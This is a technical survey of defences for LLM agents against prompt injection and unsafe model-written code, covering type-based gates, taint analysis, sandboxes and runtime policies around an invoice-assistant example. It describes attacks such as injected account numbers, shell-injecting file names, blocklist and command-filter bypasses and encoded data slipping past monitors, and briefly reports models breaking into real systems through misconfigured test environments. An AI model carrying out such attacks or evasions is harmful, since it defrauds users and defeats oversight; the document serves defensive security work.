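The guarantee covers only Scala code. When a program starts another program, the compiler cannot check what the second one does, and the only protection left is a list of permitted commands. One example in TACIT's documentation requests permission to run `pip` and `python`. A model with those permissions can run any Python script it is able to write to disk.

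Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands, such as `git diff` and `sbt`, and adding an operating-system sandbox. But `sbt`, Scala's build tool, executes code from the project's build file, so an agent allowed to edit that file can bypass safe mode.

### A gate that generated code has to pass

TACIT's experiments mostly concern what flows out of a sealed value. ELBA, the Haskell system in *Language-Based Agent Control* (called TypeGuard in an earlier version), also controls what flows into a sink. For example, its bibliography agent can write only DBLP entries, which have the opaque type `Trusted Bib`.

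An opaque type isn't enough when the model writes the program, because the model could ignore the function that appends a trusted entry and write a made-up one to the file with Haskell's standard `writeFile`. ELBA prevents this with a second type, an effect type called `BibIO` that only the library's own functions can produce. The model's whole program must have the type `BibIO ()`, where `()` means that it returns nothing of interest. `writeFile` returns an `IO` action instead, so the type checker rejects a program that uses it.

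The same pair of types would suit the invoice assistant:

```haskell
accountOnFile :: SupplierId -> PayIO PayableAccount
pay           :: PayableAccount -> Amount -> PayIO ()
```

If the assistant requires a program of type `PayIO ()`, the model can write one that loops, sorts, filters and compares freely. The program can't turn a string from an email into a `PayableAccount` or contact the bank's server except through `pay`. It can still pay the wrong supplier or pay the right one twice.

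ELBA's developers tested the bibliography agent on 100 computer science topics against an ordinary agent with a web search tool. Both used Claude Sonnet 5. The ordinary agent got the authors, year or DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, while the bibliography agent made no such errors in 925. The ordinary agent also called the model about four times as often, because it couldn't process its search results with code.

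ELBA checks file access partly at compile time and partly at run time. The compiler rejects generated code that tries to read `"/etc/passwd"`, because the function for reading files takes an opaque `Path`, not a string. A program that has a path to one directory can use the `//` operator to get a path to something inside it, so it can also contain `root // "../../etc/passwd"`. This expression passes the type check, but the operator fails at run time when it resolves the path and finds that it leads outside the directory. This check has to happen at run time because the compiler can't follow directories and links on a disk.

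### Programs that ask for more programs

Each call to ELBA's `agent` function produces one complete program, but an agent often has to look at some data before it can decide what to do. ELBA therefore lets a generated program call `agent` itself:

```haskell
do orders <- findOrders "Norden Paper"
   agent tools ("Decide which of these to pay: " ++ show orders)
```

The second model call receives the orders and writes another program. Because the call appears inside a `PayIO` program, the compiler infers that the new program must also have the type `PayIO ()`. The first program can impose a stricter type on the second. If it requires a `Bool`, the second can only compute a yes or a no. The first program can't require a program of type `IO ()`, because that wouldn't type-check inside a `PayIO` program.

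*Language-Based Agent Control* includes a proof that any property the host language guarantees for every well-typed program also holds when programs contain calls to `agent`. Each such call can be replaced with an ordinary function that fetches text, type-checks it and runs it, which uses only what the language could already do. The same argument applies at each level of nesting, up to a fixed depth. The proof treats the model as an arbitrary source of programs, so it holds even if an attacker controls the model completely.

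Still, the model that wrote the second program has read the orders, and an order may contain text from a supplier. The program's type is `PayIO ()` whether or not that text includes an instruction.

### Types outside, labels inside

ELBA relies on LIO, an existing Haskell library for information-flow control, for this problem. LIO keeps a current label for each computation, as FIDES does for a conversation. In one example from *Language-Based Agent Control*, a program fetches a web page from an untrusted site and then writes the page's contents to the user. The compiler accepts the program, but LIO stops it when it tries to write to the user.

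Haskell's types therefore ensure that generated code does everything through LIO, which compares the labels at run time, much like the dispatcher in the previous section. A sub-agent can read untrusted text in a separate computation and return its answer in a labelled wrapper, so the main computation's label doesn't change. Unlike Willison's quarantined model, the sub-agent may use tools, as long as LIO allows each call under the sub-agent's current label.

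The developers tried ELBA on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with four models. Every model resisted all of the benchmark's own attacks even with the policies off, so those attacks could not test the policies. The developers then modified ELBA to simulate a worse attacker. In ELBA, only sub-agents read outside data. Whenever that data contained the attack's marker, the modified system replaced the sub-agent's task with the attacker's text. There were 735 such cases for each model and setting.

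| Model | Attacks resisted, policies on | Same, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on | Same, policies off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 735 | 425 | 351 | 523 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 735 | 460 | 312 | 557 |
| GPT-5.4 | 735 | 621 | 338 | 558 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 735 | 540 | 294 | 494 |

(AgentDojo's scorer had counted 29 further attacks as successes for visiting a fixed web address. The developers reviewed each one and found no violation.)

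This is stronger evidence than a low success rate for one fixed attack text, because the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker's wording is. A type check achieves little, however, when the type is permissive. With the policies off, ELBA still type-checked every generated program, but the Slack functions had the plain type `IO`, and between 114 and 310 attacks per model succeeded. The protection came from the run-time labels, which also reduced the number of completed tasks by between a third and nearly half.

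The same experiments compare ELBA with CaMeL. With policies on and no attack, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. With policies off, ELBA completed 14 to 18 and CaMeL 13 to 17. ELBA probably benefits from being able to read a message before deciding what to do, but each system enforced its own policies, so ELBA may have completed more partly because its rules permit more. With only 21 tasks, the confidence interval for the difference also includes zero for at least one model. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL to run.

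These results don't show whether ELBA or CaMeL is more secure. Both resisted every ordinary attack, with or without policies, and the developers ran the simulated attacker only against ELBA. They expect CaMeL would have stopped it too.

### Checking the plan before reading any data

TACIT and ELBA let the model see some results and then write more code, so their checks have to work even when an attacker has influenced the program. Erik Meijer's proposal *Guardians of the Agents* avoids this by having the model write the whole program before it reads any data, as in CaMeL. A verifier then examines the program. Odersky and colleagues describe the method as checking *preconditions* and *postconditions*, which state what must be true before and after each step. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, does this checking.

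For the invoice assistant, a precondition on `pay` might require that the account is the one on file for the order's supplier and that the amount is no higher than the order's total. The solver would search for an order for which the model's plan breaks this rule, and would accept the plan only if no such order can exist. Such a precondition can express more than `PayableAccount` because it relates the account, the supplier and the amount to one another.

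However, somebody has to write the conditions, and Odersky and colleagues object that precise specifications are often unavailable or impractical. That seems too pessimistic for a condition like "pay at most the order's total", but fair for "answer the supplier's complaint politely". The other drawback, which CaMeL shares, is inflexibility. A task like sorting out a disputed invoice needs a second plan, and the model that writes it will already have read something untrusted.

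### Running only a safe part of Python

Most agents write Python, which has neither tracked capabilities nor effect types. *STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) restricts the language instead. A developer writes a configuration that lists the packages, built-in functions, tools and parts of Python's grammar that generated code may use. STELP parses the model's program and rejects it if the grammar check fails. Otherwise, it runs the program one statement at a time through its own interpreter, which checks each function call against the configuration and adds time limits and retries to tool calls.

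This resembles Semantic Kernel's repaired validator, but checks whole programs rather than single expressions. It doesn't use a type checker, so it can't track whether a value from an email ends up in a payment. If the configuration permits `pay`, the program can call it with any account.

Shinde and colleagues tested STELP on 164 harmless Python functions and 470 versions to which another model had added something dangerous, such as an endless loop or a call to `eval`. STELP blocked all the dangerous versions and ran 98.1% of the harmless functions. CodeShield, a scanner from Meta that looks for known bad patterns, blocked 68% of the dangerous versions and allowed 93% of the harmless functions.

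The comparison is biased in STELP's favor. Its developers had built the configuration by finding the fewest permissions that let those same harmless functions run, so nearly anything a model then inserted was bound to use a function or package that wasn't on the list. Nobody tried to write harmful code using only permitted functions and packages, which is what an attacker would try first. The result does support the general preference for allowlists over blocklists.

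When STELP blocks a program, a second model generates an explanation of the reason, which the first model uses to try again. This repaired 90.2% of the programs in fewer than two retries, while 8% still failed after ten. Compared with ordinary Python, STELP added a median of 0.19 milliseconds to execution time, though one program took 520 milliseconds longer.

Because STELP runs a program statement by statement, it can stop at a forbidden statement only after the earlier ones have run. In one of Shinde and colleagues' examples, the model's program searches Wikipedia, stores something in a database and finally tries to open a network connection. STELP stops it at the last line, after the program has changed the database. Scala's or Haskell's compiler would have rejected a program with a forbidden last line before running any of it. If the invoice assistant used STELP and an earlier line made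 a payment, the payment would already have gone through when STELP stopped the program.

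## Can existing programs be checked without rewriting them?

The checks so far require changing the program to use new parameter types, a dispatcher with labels, or generated code in Scala or Haskell. A company whose invoice assistant has 50,000 lines of Python, with `str` as the type of nearly everything, may not want to make those changes. It can instead use a separate tool for *static taint analysis*, which searches the existing code, without running it, for paths along which data could travel from a declared source to a declared sink. The rules are much the same as for taint qualifiers in type systems, but the tool infers the labels, so nobody has to change a function's declared types.

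### From the model's reply to a shell

Suppose the assistant converts attachments like this:

```python
def pick_attachment(email: Email) -> str:
    reply = model.ask("Which attachment is the invoice?\n" + email.body)
    return reply.strip()

def convert(name: str) -> None:
    subprocess.run("pdftotext " + name + " -", shell=True)

def handle(email: Email) -> None:
    convert(pick_attachment(email))
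```

An ordinary type checker accepts this code. Pysa, an open-source analyser that Facebook (2021) presented with a similar example, can find the flaw. The team declares the source and the sink in a separate file, in a notation based on Python's type annotations:

```python
def llm.Model.ask(self, prompt) -> TaintSource[ModelReply]: ...
def subprocess.run(args: TaintSink[CommandExecution]): ...
```

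A rule in another file then forbids `ModelReply` data from reaching `CommandExecution`. Pysa already includes declarations for many common libraries, according to Pyre's *Pysa (Static Analysis for Security)*, so the team may need to add only the source and the rule.

Pysa analyses the program in rounds and builds a summary of each function, which records what taint the function returns and which of its arguments reach a sink:

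1. `ask` returns a model reply, and `strip` keeps the taint. The summary of `pick_attachment` therefore records that it returns a model reply.
2. `convert` joins `name` into a command and runs it. Its summary records that `name` reaches command execution.
3. `handle` passes the result of `pick_attachment` to `convert`. Pysa combines the two summaries, finds the forbidden flow and reports the path.

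The team can fix the flaw by looking up the attachment and using the file name the program assigned when it saved the file. The warning then disappears, because no part of the reply ends up in the command. If `convert` instead checks the reply against a list of safe names and then uses the reply itself, Pysa still reports a flow, because it tracks where data goes without taking the result of the check into account.

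To silence that false alarm, the programmer declares the function a *sanitiser*, meaning that it removes taint. The declaration amounts to an endorsement, but it's in a configuration file, where someone who later weakens the check may not think to look. Pyre's documentation also warns against declaring sanitisers too broadly. Escaping HTML makes text safe to display, but if the declaration removes every kind of taint, Pyre will also miss a flow of that text into a SQL query.

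Pysa can treat the condition of every `if` statement as a sink. With that setting, it would report the earlier program that deletes a supplier when the model outputs "yes", but it would also report every harmless branch on model output.

### Taint on the far side of a model call

The example treats every model reply as untrusted, so Pysa doesn't have to work out how the reply depends on the email. That suits a team that also worries about the model's own mistakes. A team with hundreds of warnings may prefer to start with the flows an outsider can influence. It would then mark the email as the source, and Pysa would have to follow the data through the model call.

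An analyser normally reads a function's code to find out which arguments affect its result, but the code of `model.ask` only sends a request over a network, and nothing in the program describes what the model does with the prompt. The analyser could assume that every input taints the output, but this gives false alarms when the model ignores an input, such as a supplier's name in a prompt that asks for today's date. It could instead assume that taint stops at the call, but then it would miss the path from the thief's email to the shell.

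Established analysers differ on whether they track untrusted data through a model call. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, and Semgrep never treat a model's reply as a source of untrusted data, so they miss any flow through the model. By contrast, when Pysa lacks enough information about a function, it assumes that taint passes from the arguments to the result, according to Pyre's *Advanced Topics*.

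The support GitHub has added for model calls this year mainly covers what is sent to the model. The July release notes, GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0* (2026), list a new JavaScript and TypeScript check that finds users' text flowing into a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. They also list new sinks for prompts to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, but no source for the models' replies. In February, GitHub added an experimental check for prompt injection in Python. Psalm's *TaintedLlmPrompt* describes a similar warning in that PHP analyser.

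These checks find places where an outsider can influence the model. That's worth a warning if the outsider's text reaches the system prompt, but an invoice assistant has to put emails into prompts to do its job. The danger lies in how the program uses the model's replies, and to check that, a team has to declare those replies as untrusted sources itself.

### Which inputs show up in the output

Xu and colleagues propose a compromise called PRISM, which decides separately for each input to a prompt whether it influences the reply. It uses 25 labels for what can happen to an input. The model may copy it word for word, paraphrase it, summarise it, reduce it to a score or a decision, or make no visible use of it. Four of the labels count as blocked:

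```text
blocked  =  {ignored, missing context, missing capabilities, policy refusal}

reach(p)          if and only if  p has at least one label outside "blocked"
reply is tainted  if and only if  some input p is tainted and reach(p)
```

Xu and colleagues developed the labels using a collection of open-source Python programs that call models. An agent reconstructed each prompt, filled the gaps with plausible values and ran it, which produced 8,119 input-output pairs. Three models then labelled every pair, and a label counted if at least two chose it. Their agreement was substantial (0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Only 7% of the inputs were fully blocked.

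The security test used 353 pairs of an input and a sink, from 62 files that contained at least one dangerous function. Three reviewers judged whether an attacker who controlled the input could influence what reached the sink, and found that they could in 110 cases. In the results below, *precision* is the share of reported flows that are real, and *recall* is the share of real flows that the method reports.

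| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Report every combination | 31.2% | 100% |
| Ask a model directly (DeepSeek, the best of four) | 58.1% | 68.2% |
| PRISM with GPT-5.5 | 72.5% | 93.6% |

PRISM is clearly the best of the three, but probably little of its advantage comes from the labels. The first method reports a flow even if the program never passes the reply to that sink, which an ordinary taint analyser wouldn't do. PRISM has a second step, in which a model reads the code and judges whether the reply reaches the sink. In the table, PRISM avoided about 200 of the first method's 243 false alarms. Fewer than 40 of those 200 can have come from inputs with one of the four blocked labels, so the second step must have removed the rest. A conventional analyser that assumes every input matters would be a fairer baseline, but Xu and colleagues didn't test one.

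The labels are also weak against an attacker, because they describe what the model did with an ordinary value. A model that usually ignores the email it is given could still follow an instruction in a later one. In the test, 4 of the 30 combinations labeled "ignored" were real flows. Counting a refusal as blocked is also risky, since another model may not refuse.

In a further test on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, PRISM classified all 12 cases correctly. The cases were six known vulnerabilities, each tested before and after its repair. PRISM classified one of the repaired versions as not vulnerable because the model now refused the attacker's request.

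The labels may be more useful for deciding which warnings to read first. When the model wrote shell commands, 7 of 8 combinations were real flows, and when it wrote code, 52 of 61 were. None of the 11 combinations with a general summary was a real flow.

### A search through 4,772 repositories

*TaintP2X*, which its developers presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in April 2026, covers the other half of the path, from the model's reply to the sink. He, Wang and colleagues, in *TaintP2X*, built it on Pysa and supplied the missing sources themselves:

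1. They listed 97 ways to call a model, 49 from model providers and 48 from libraries such as LangChain. Many programs wrap these calls in functions of their own, so a language model reads the code around each call and adds the wrappers to the list.
2. Pysa searches for paths from these sources to 236 sinks, including functions that run code, query databases, open files and make network requests.
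3. A language model reads each path and discards it if the prompt is fixed text or if the program cleans the reply adequately on the way.

The last step does not cover some accidents. For example, a model given a fixed prompt for a monthly clean-up query can still return an `UPDATE` without a `WHERE` clause.

TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known vulnerabilities (77.1% recall), including both flaws in LangChain's calculator. An earlier tool, LLMSmith, found 17. Almost all of the difference comes from flaws involving SQL, files or network requests, which LLMSmith couldn't analyse. Of the 22 flaws involving code or command execution, TaintP2X found 18 and LLMSmith 17. TaintP2X was weaker on SQL, where it found 4 of 7.

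He and colleagues then ran it on 4,772 public repositories that call models, contain dangerous functions and have at least 50 stars on GitHub. They also measured what each step contributed:

| Steps in use | Reports | Real flaws | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pysa with the listed sources | 218 | 79 | 139 |
| With wrappers added | 263 | 95 | 168 |
| With wrappers and the final filter | 114 | 78 | 36 |

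The filter cut the share of false alarms from nearly two thirds of reports to just under a third, but it also discarded real flaws. He et al. count 4 discarded flaws, but the number of real flaws reported fell from 95 to 78, which implies 17.

Some of the alarms that He and colleagues count as false may be real. They count calls that start a program from an argument list without a shell as false alarms because they consider them unexploitable. But a program started this way can still treat an argument as an option that runs a command, as the flaw in xidown showed.

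He and colleagues report 101 paths in total across 75 projects, and 74 of the paths end in code or command execution. They submitted 40 issues to the projects' developers, who confirmed 7 and had fixed 5. The confirmed flaws show that the method finds real problems in code that people use, but they are a small share of the total, partly because He and colleagues left out flaws that were already public, had little impact or occurred only in test code.

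One of their case studies shows why it's hard to automate the judgement of whether a filter makes untrusted output safe. AnyNode, a component of the visual workflow tool ComfyUI, runs Python that a model writes. It first removes code that uses names on a forbidden list, such as `eval` and `open`. The list omits `io.FileIO`, which can also write files, so He and colleagues could use it to create a file. If a programmer had declared that filter a sanitiser in Pysa, Pysa would have stopped reporting the flaw.

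### A compiler that runs the analysis

An agent language can build the declarations into its compiler. DeepClause turns a description of an agent in ordinary prose into a program in DML, a language based on Prolog, in which programmers write facts and rules. A DML program says explicitly which tools the model may call. For the invoice assistant, a tool might look roughly like this:

```prolog
tool(convert(Command, Text), "Convert an attachment to text") :-
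    exec(shell_exec(command: Command), Text).
```

DeepClause's *Static taint analysis for LLM agents* describes an analyser of about 200 lines that programmers can turn on at compile time. It treats user input, model replies and tool arguments as untrusted sources. It gives a critical warning when data from these sources flows into a shell or code evaluation, and a high-severity warning when the data flows into the system prompt. The tool above would get a critical warning because the model supplies `Command`.

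Python analysers, like type checkers, may fail to trace a tool call's arguments when a dispatcher looks up the tool by name. A team can avoid this by declaring every tool's parameters as sources of untrusted data, which DML in effect does for them.

The analyser gives a medium warning whenever a model receives a conversation that contains a user's message. Almost every assistant does this, so the warning does little to distinguish safe assistants from dangerous ones. The analyser also examines each rule of a DML program separately, so it would miss a path like the one from `pick_attachment` to `convert`, where no single function contains both the source and the sink. It doesn't recognise checks that make a value safe. DeepClause lists fixes for these last two limitations as planned improvements. Neither DeepClause nor LLMEffect, which has a similar analyser, reports measurements of missed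 flows or false alarms.

### Compared with a typed gate

Taint analysis catches the most important bypass of `LiteralString`, which is the `Any` type that `json.loads` gives to a parsed reply. Pysa ignores that type and by default carries the taint through the parser, so it still reports the query that reaches `run_sql`. A `cast` doesn't prevent the report either.

A typed gate catches other flows that Pysa misses. By default, Pyre explains, Pysa assumes that functions don't change their arguments:

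```python
def add_part(parts: list[str], part: str) -> None:
    parts.append(part)

parts: list[str] = []
add_part(parts, reply)
run_sql(parts[0])
```

Pysa loses the taint inside `add_part`. An option makes Pysa track such changes, but it slows the analysis and causes more false alarms. If `run_sql` requires a `LiteralString`, the type checker rejects the last line because `parts[0]` is a `str`.

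Both methods reject safe code, but for different reasons. `LiteralString` rejects a query that the program loaded from its own configuration file, because that text isn't in the source code. Pysa would accept the query if nobody had declared the file a source of untrusted data. But Pysa may raise an alarm about a harmless field of an object, because it sometimes treats a whole object as tainted when only part of it is. A programmer can see from a type error which type the function requires, whereas someone has to read each path the analyser reports and decide whether it's real. At TaintP2X's rate of false alarms, a team could reasonably review the reports but would struggle to block every build that produces a report.

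Taint analysis takes much less work to start using than typed gates. Facebook's *Pysa* says that covering a new web framework generally takes a few lines of configuration, and a company can do the same for its model library without editing the assistant's code. Typed gates require changing the sinks and every caller that builds commands from ordinary strings. After that, each function's declaration includes the requirement, so the next programmer will see it.

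Suppose a colleague later adds a function `print_label(name: str)`, which passes `name` to `subprocess.run` in a shell command. Pysa infers that `name` reaches a known sink and reports any call that passes the model's reply to `print_label`. A type checker reports no error because both functions accept a string, so the team needs its lint rule against direct calls to `subprocess.run` to catch this.

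If the new sink is in a library whose code the analyser can't read, as with numexpr's hidden call to `eval`, someone has to declare it before either method treats it as dangerous. With Pysa, the declaration takes one line if a suitable rule exists, and the next run checks all existing calls. With types, the team has to put the function behind a gate or correct the library's stub, and the checker then reports every caller that passes an ordinary string.

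## How do type checks compare with sandboxing and runtime policy enforcement?

If a type checker or taint analyser misses a sink, it cannot limit the damage once the program is running. Sandboxes and runtime policies work at that point. A sandbox limits which files, network hosts and system calls a process can reach, whatever code it runs. A runtime policy is a rule that a program checks just before each action.

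### How a sandbox limits a process

A program can't delete a file or open a network connection by itself. It has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, by making a *system call*, and the kernel can refuse. Suppose the invoice assistant runs a price report that the model wrote in Python. On Linux, a programmer could start the report with bubblewrap, a small sandboxing tool:

```sh
bwrap --ro-bind / / --dev /dev --bind /work/reports /work/reports \
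      --unshare-net python3 report.py
```

bubblewrap uses *namespaces*, a kernel feature that gives a process its own view of part of the system. In this view, the disk is read-only except for `/work/reports`, and there is no outside network. If the report tries to delete last year's invoices, the kernel returns an error. The same happens if the report starts a shell that tries to delete them, because a child process inherits its parent's namespaces. The report can still read every file that the user can read, so a real configuration should also hide passwords and keys.

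Sandboxes often combine namespaces with other mechanisms:

- *System-call filters*, such as Linux's seccomp, make the kernel refuse whole kinds of system call. A seccomp filter can forbid a type of network connection, but it can't allow one file and forbid another, because it can't read the file name.
- *Micro virtual machines* give the program a kernel of its own on simulated hardware. A flaw in a shared kernel can let a program out of a namespace. To get out of a virtual machine, an attacker also has to break the software that simulates the hardware.
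- *Network limits* usually leave the process with a single connection, to a proxy outside the sandbox that forwards requests only to approved hosts.

None of these mechanisms records where a value came from. When the assistant pays an invoice, the proxy can check that the connection goes to the bank, but the account number is inside an encrypted message. Even a proxy that decrypts the message can't determine from the digits whether they came from the company's records or a thief's email.

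### What coding agents ship

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two designs, according to InfoQ (2026). Code that Claude writes on claude.ai runs in a temporary container on separate computers, without access to the user's files. The container uses gVisor, a program that handles system calls in place of the kernel. The coding agent Claude Code runs on the developer's machine, so it needs access to real files. At first it asked for approval before every write, shell command and network request, and users approved about 93% of these requests. This doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless.

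Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) announced a sandbox for Claude Code that uses bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. Commands can change files only in the working directory and can reach the internet only through a proxy. Anthropic says these limits also cover any scripts and programs that a command starts. The sandbox reduced approval requests by 84%, but this figure doesn't measure how many attacks it stopped.

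How well a sandbox protects a system depends on its configuration. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. A company that depends on the sandbox should turn on the setting that makes Claude Code stop instead. On Linux, the seccomp filter, which Anthropic says blocks Unix sockets (connections to other programs on the same machine), is optional. Jiangren's *Claude Code Sandboxing* warns that the sandbox also doesn't automatically cover tools that run as separate servers, so it might not limit the invoice assistant's payment tool. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured test environments had let its models break into real organisations' systems.

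### Rules on names and arguments

A runtime policy applies earlier than a sandbox, while the action is still a tool call with a name and separate arguments. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, write such policies as lists of rules. One for the invoice assistant might look roughly like this:

```text
allow pay_supplier
  when supplier == "Norden Paper"
   and account in ["DE..."]
   and amount <= 600
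```

Progent checks each call against the rules for that tool before the call runs, without using a language model. It applies the rules that forbid calls first, then the rules that allow them, and blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the policies because each request from a clerk needs different ones. It drafts a policy from the request and proposes changes as the agent reads more. An SMT solver compares each proposed policy with the current one. Progent applies the new policy if it allows only calls that the old one allowed; otherwise, somebody has to approve it. A thief's email might persuade the model to add the thief's account to the rule above, but the solver would detect the extra permission however the email was worded.

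On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. In that test, Progent approved every policy expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. This left the solver's guarantee unenforced, so the 1.0% reflects how good the model's policies were. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. The reviewer had little to do because only 6% of the policy updates were expansions.

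*Progent*'s guarantee covers only what the policy expresses. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that malicious tool results may cause a policy update to loosen the rules. The solver prevents the second problem only if whoever approves expansions of the policy refuses the bad ones. Shi and colleagues also exclude from their scope attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as text that makes an agent prefer the attacker's product among several valid choices.

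Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, let a rule call an ordinary function:

```text
rule @new_account
trigger pay_supplier
check !account_on_file
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Whenever the agent is about to pay, AgentSpec calls `account_on_file`, a programmer-written Python function that can query the company's records. If the function returns false, AgentSpec prompts the user to decide what to do. Progent's rules can compare arguments only with values in the policy, so someone has to keep the policy's list of accounts up to date.

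Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. Its rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run. The share is over 90% without two categories in which the agent never wrote the flaw it had been asked for. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the result is weak evidence of how well the rules would catch risks that nobody foresaw. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model flagged 87.26% of the risky code in cases that weren't among the examples it was given.

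When an agent runs whole programs, runtime policy rules have to analyze source code. One AgentSpec rule prompts the user about any program that would contact a site outside an approved list and also print something. The rule doesn't check whether the printed text came from that site, although Wang and colleagues note that data-flow analysis could make the rule more accurate.

Companies already manage permissions with rule languages such as Cedar and those built into Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. Shi and colleagues consider these unsuited to agents because an agent's needs change as it works. However, many of the invoice assistant's limits never change. "No payment over 5,000 euros without a clerk" applies to every email, and an existing policy engine can enforce it if the dispatcher consults the engine before each payment. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with other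 defences against prompt injection but not with these engines, so their results don't show whether Progent or an existing engine is better for fixed rules.

Policies are least reliable when a tool accepts a whole shell command as one string. A *command filter* decides whether to run the string, which only works if the filter interprets it exactly as the shell will. Paganini (2026), in *GuardFall Flaw Hits 10 of 11 Popular Open-Source AI Agents*, reports that the security company Adversa AI surveyed 11 agents and found that attackers could get past the command filters of 10. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, consider coding agents' improvised shell scripts harder to analyse than structured tool calls.

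### Checking where the arguments came from

A list of approved values can't distinguish a good use of a value from a bad one. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) describes an office agent whose users sometimes ask it to email a colleague called Lily. In another task, the user only wants to delete a calendar event, but an injected instruction makes the agent send Lily an email the attacker wrote. A list that includes Lily lets the attack through, but removing her would stop the agent from doing the legitimate tasks.

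Agent-Sentry records the source of every argument and checks each consequential call in up to three steps:

1. A classifier compares the sequence of calls and the sources of their arguments with earlier runs, both legitimate and attacked. It allows the call, blocks it or passes it on as ambiguous.
2. For an ambiguous call, Agent-Sentry checks whether the sensitive values appeared in earlier legitimate runs and came from a trusted source this time.
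3. If that doesn't settle the matter, a language model compares the call with the user's request.

In Lily's case, the first two steps are inconclusive because her address came from an untrusted tool result. The model then blocks the email because the user never asked for one.

Sequeira and colleagues report that Agent-Sentry blocks 94.3% of attacks and allows 95.1% of legitimate runs on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark of open-ended tasks. But they got those figures by testing Agent-Sentry on the same recorded runs they had used to fit its rules. When they kept the test runs separate, the same version blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of legitimate runs. Progent blocked fewer attacks (88.4%) but allowed more legitimate runs (93.7%). Sequeira and colleagues gave Progent one fixed policy per agent, although its designers intended a model to write a new one for each task.

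Agent-Sentry's main weakness is that it relies on the agent's own model to report the source of each value. The program checks some of these reports, for example by searching for the value in its supposed source text, but an attacker may still influence them. Sequeira and colleagues also concede that a realistic fake invoice with the attacker's account number, which is what the thief in the invoice assistant's case would send, may pass the final check.

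### Holding an action until more is known

Progent and Agent-Sentry have to decide before each call, when an attack may still look like ordinary work. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, describe a system that can wait. Kairos runs the whole agent in a micro virtual machine and checks every file operation and network request that crosses its boundary, whether a tool call or a script caused it. In one example, a guide on the web tells a coding agent to install a small program that runs whenever the agent commits its work:

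1. The agent writes the program to disk. Kairos can't tell whether this is legitimate, so it stores the file in a temporary layer that only the agent can see.
2. The agent continues and commits its work, which starts the program.
3. The program tries to send the user's private key to the attacker, and Kairos's policy refuses.
4. A second language model examines what happened and discards the program.

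Kairos can hold some network requests too. It gives the agent a stand-in reply and sends the real request only after the second model approves it. This doesn't work when the agent requests a web page, because the agent needs the contents to continue. In that case, the second model has to decide immediately. The second model can never overrule a refusal by the policy.

If the virtual machine and the monitor work correctly, no file change or request takes effect outside the virtual machine until Kairos releases it, even if an attacker controls the agent completely. Kairos doesn't guarantee that it releases only the right actions. It can't follow a value through a language model, so it looks for matching text at the boundary. It therefore holds a payment if the agent changes how it writes a trusted account number. More seriously, it may fail to recognise a password that the agent has encoded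 and send it out.

Hempel and colleagues compared Kairos with other defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4.1, and took most of the AgentDyn results from that benchmark's developers, who used GPT-4o:

| Defence | AgentDojo: successful attacks | AgentDojo: tasks finished without an attack | AgentDyn: successful attacks | AgentDyn: tasks finished without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 37.8% | 53.3% |
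| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 1.7% | 51.7% |

Progent's 11.5% is much worse than the 1.0% its designers reported. The models and test setups differed, so neither figure is a safe prediction for another agent. On AgentDyn, where the agent discovers what to do as it goes, Progent matched Kairos at blocking attacks but finished hardly any tasks.

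Hempel and colleagues also tested a strict version of Kairos that refuses every action its policy can't approve. It let through about as many attacks as the full version but finished only 42.7% of the AgentDojo tasks. On these tests, the policy provides the security, and holding actions for a second opinion lets the agent finish tasks that the strict version fails. On another benchmark, an attacker who rewrote each injection over several rounds succeeded in 8.8% of cases. The successful attacks were on tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document.

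These benchmarks simulate their tools inside a single program, so there was no virtual machine boundary to monitor, and Hempel and colleagues gave Kairos the tool names and arguments instead. A deployed Kairos would have to base its decisions on file operations and web requests alone, and might make worse decisions than it did in these tests.

### Four faults in the invoice assistant

The first fault is the file name `invoice.pdf; rm -r archive`. The type checker rejects the code that passes the model's string to the typed `pdf_to_text`. A runtime policy stops the attack if its rules specify acceptable file names, but not if they only allow the converter to run. In a sandbox, the shell still runs the second command, but it deletes the archive only if the archive is inside the writable folder.

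An AI model might output a thief's valid account number in place of a supplier's. A payment function that requires a `PayableAccount` forces the program to compare the number with the supplier's records. A runtime policy can make the same comparison, but the type also ensures that no type-checked code can skip it. The sandbox allows the payment because the bank is an approved host.

In the third case, the generated price-report program deletes invoices outside its folder. Python's types don't help, because any function that runs generated code accepts this program too. Scala's safe mode or ELBA would stop it, partly through checks at run time. A runtime policy receives the whole program as one argument, so it can only be applied by predicting from the text what the program will do. With the sandbox, the kernel refuses the deletion when the program attempts it, so no prediction is needed.

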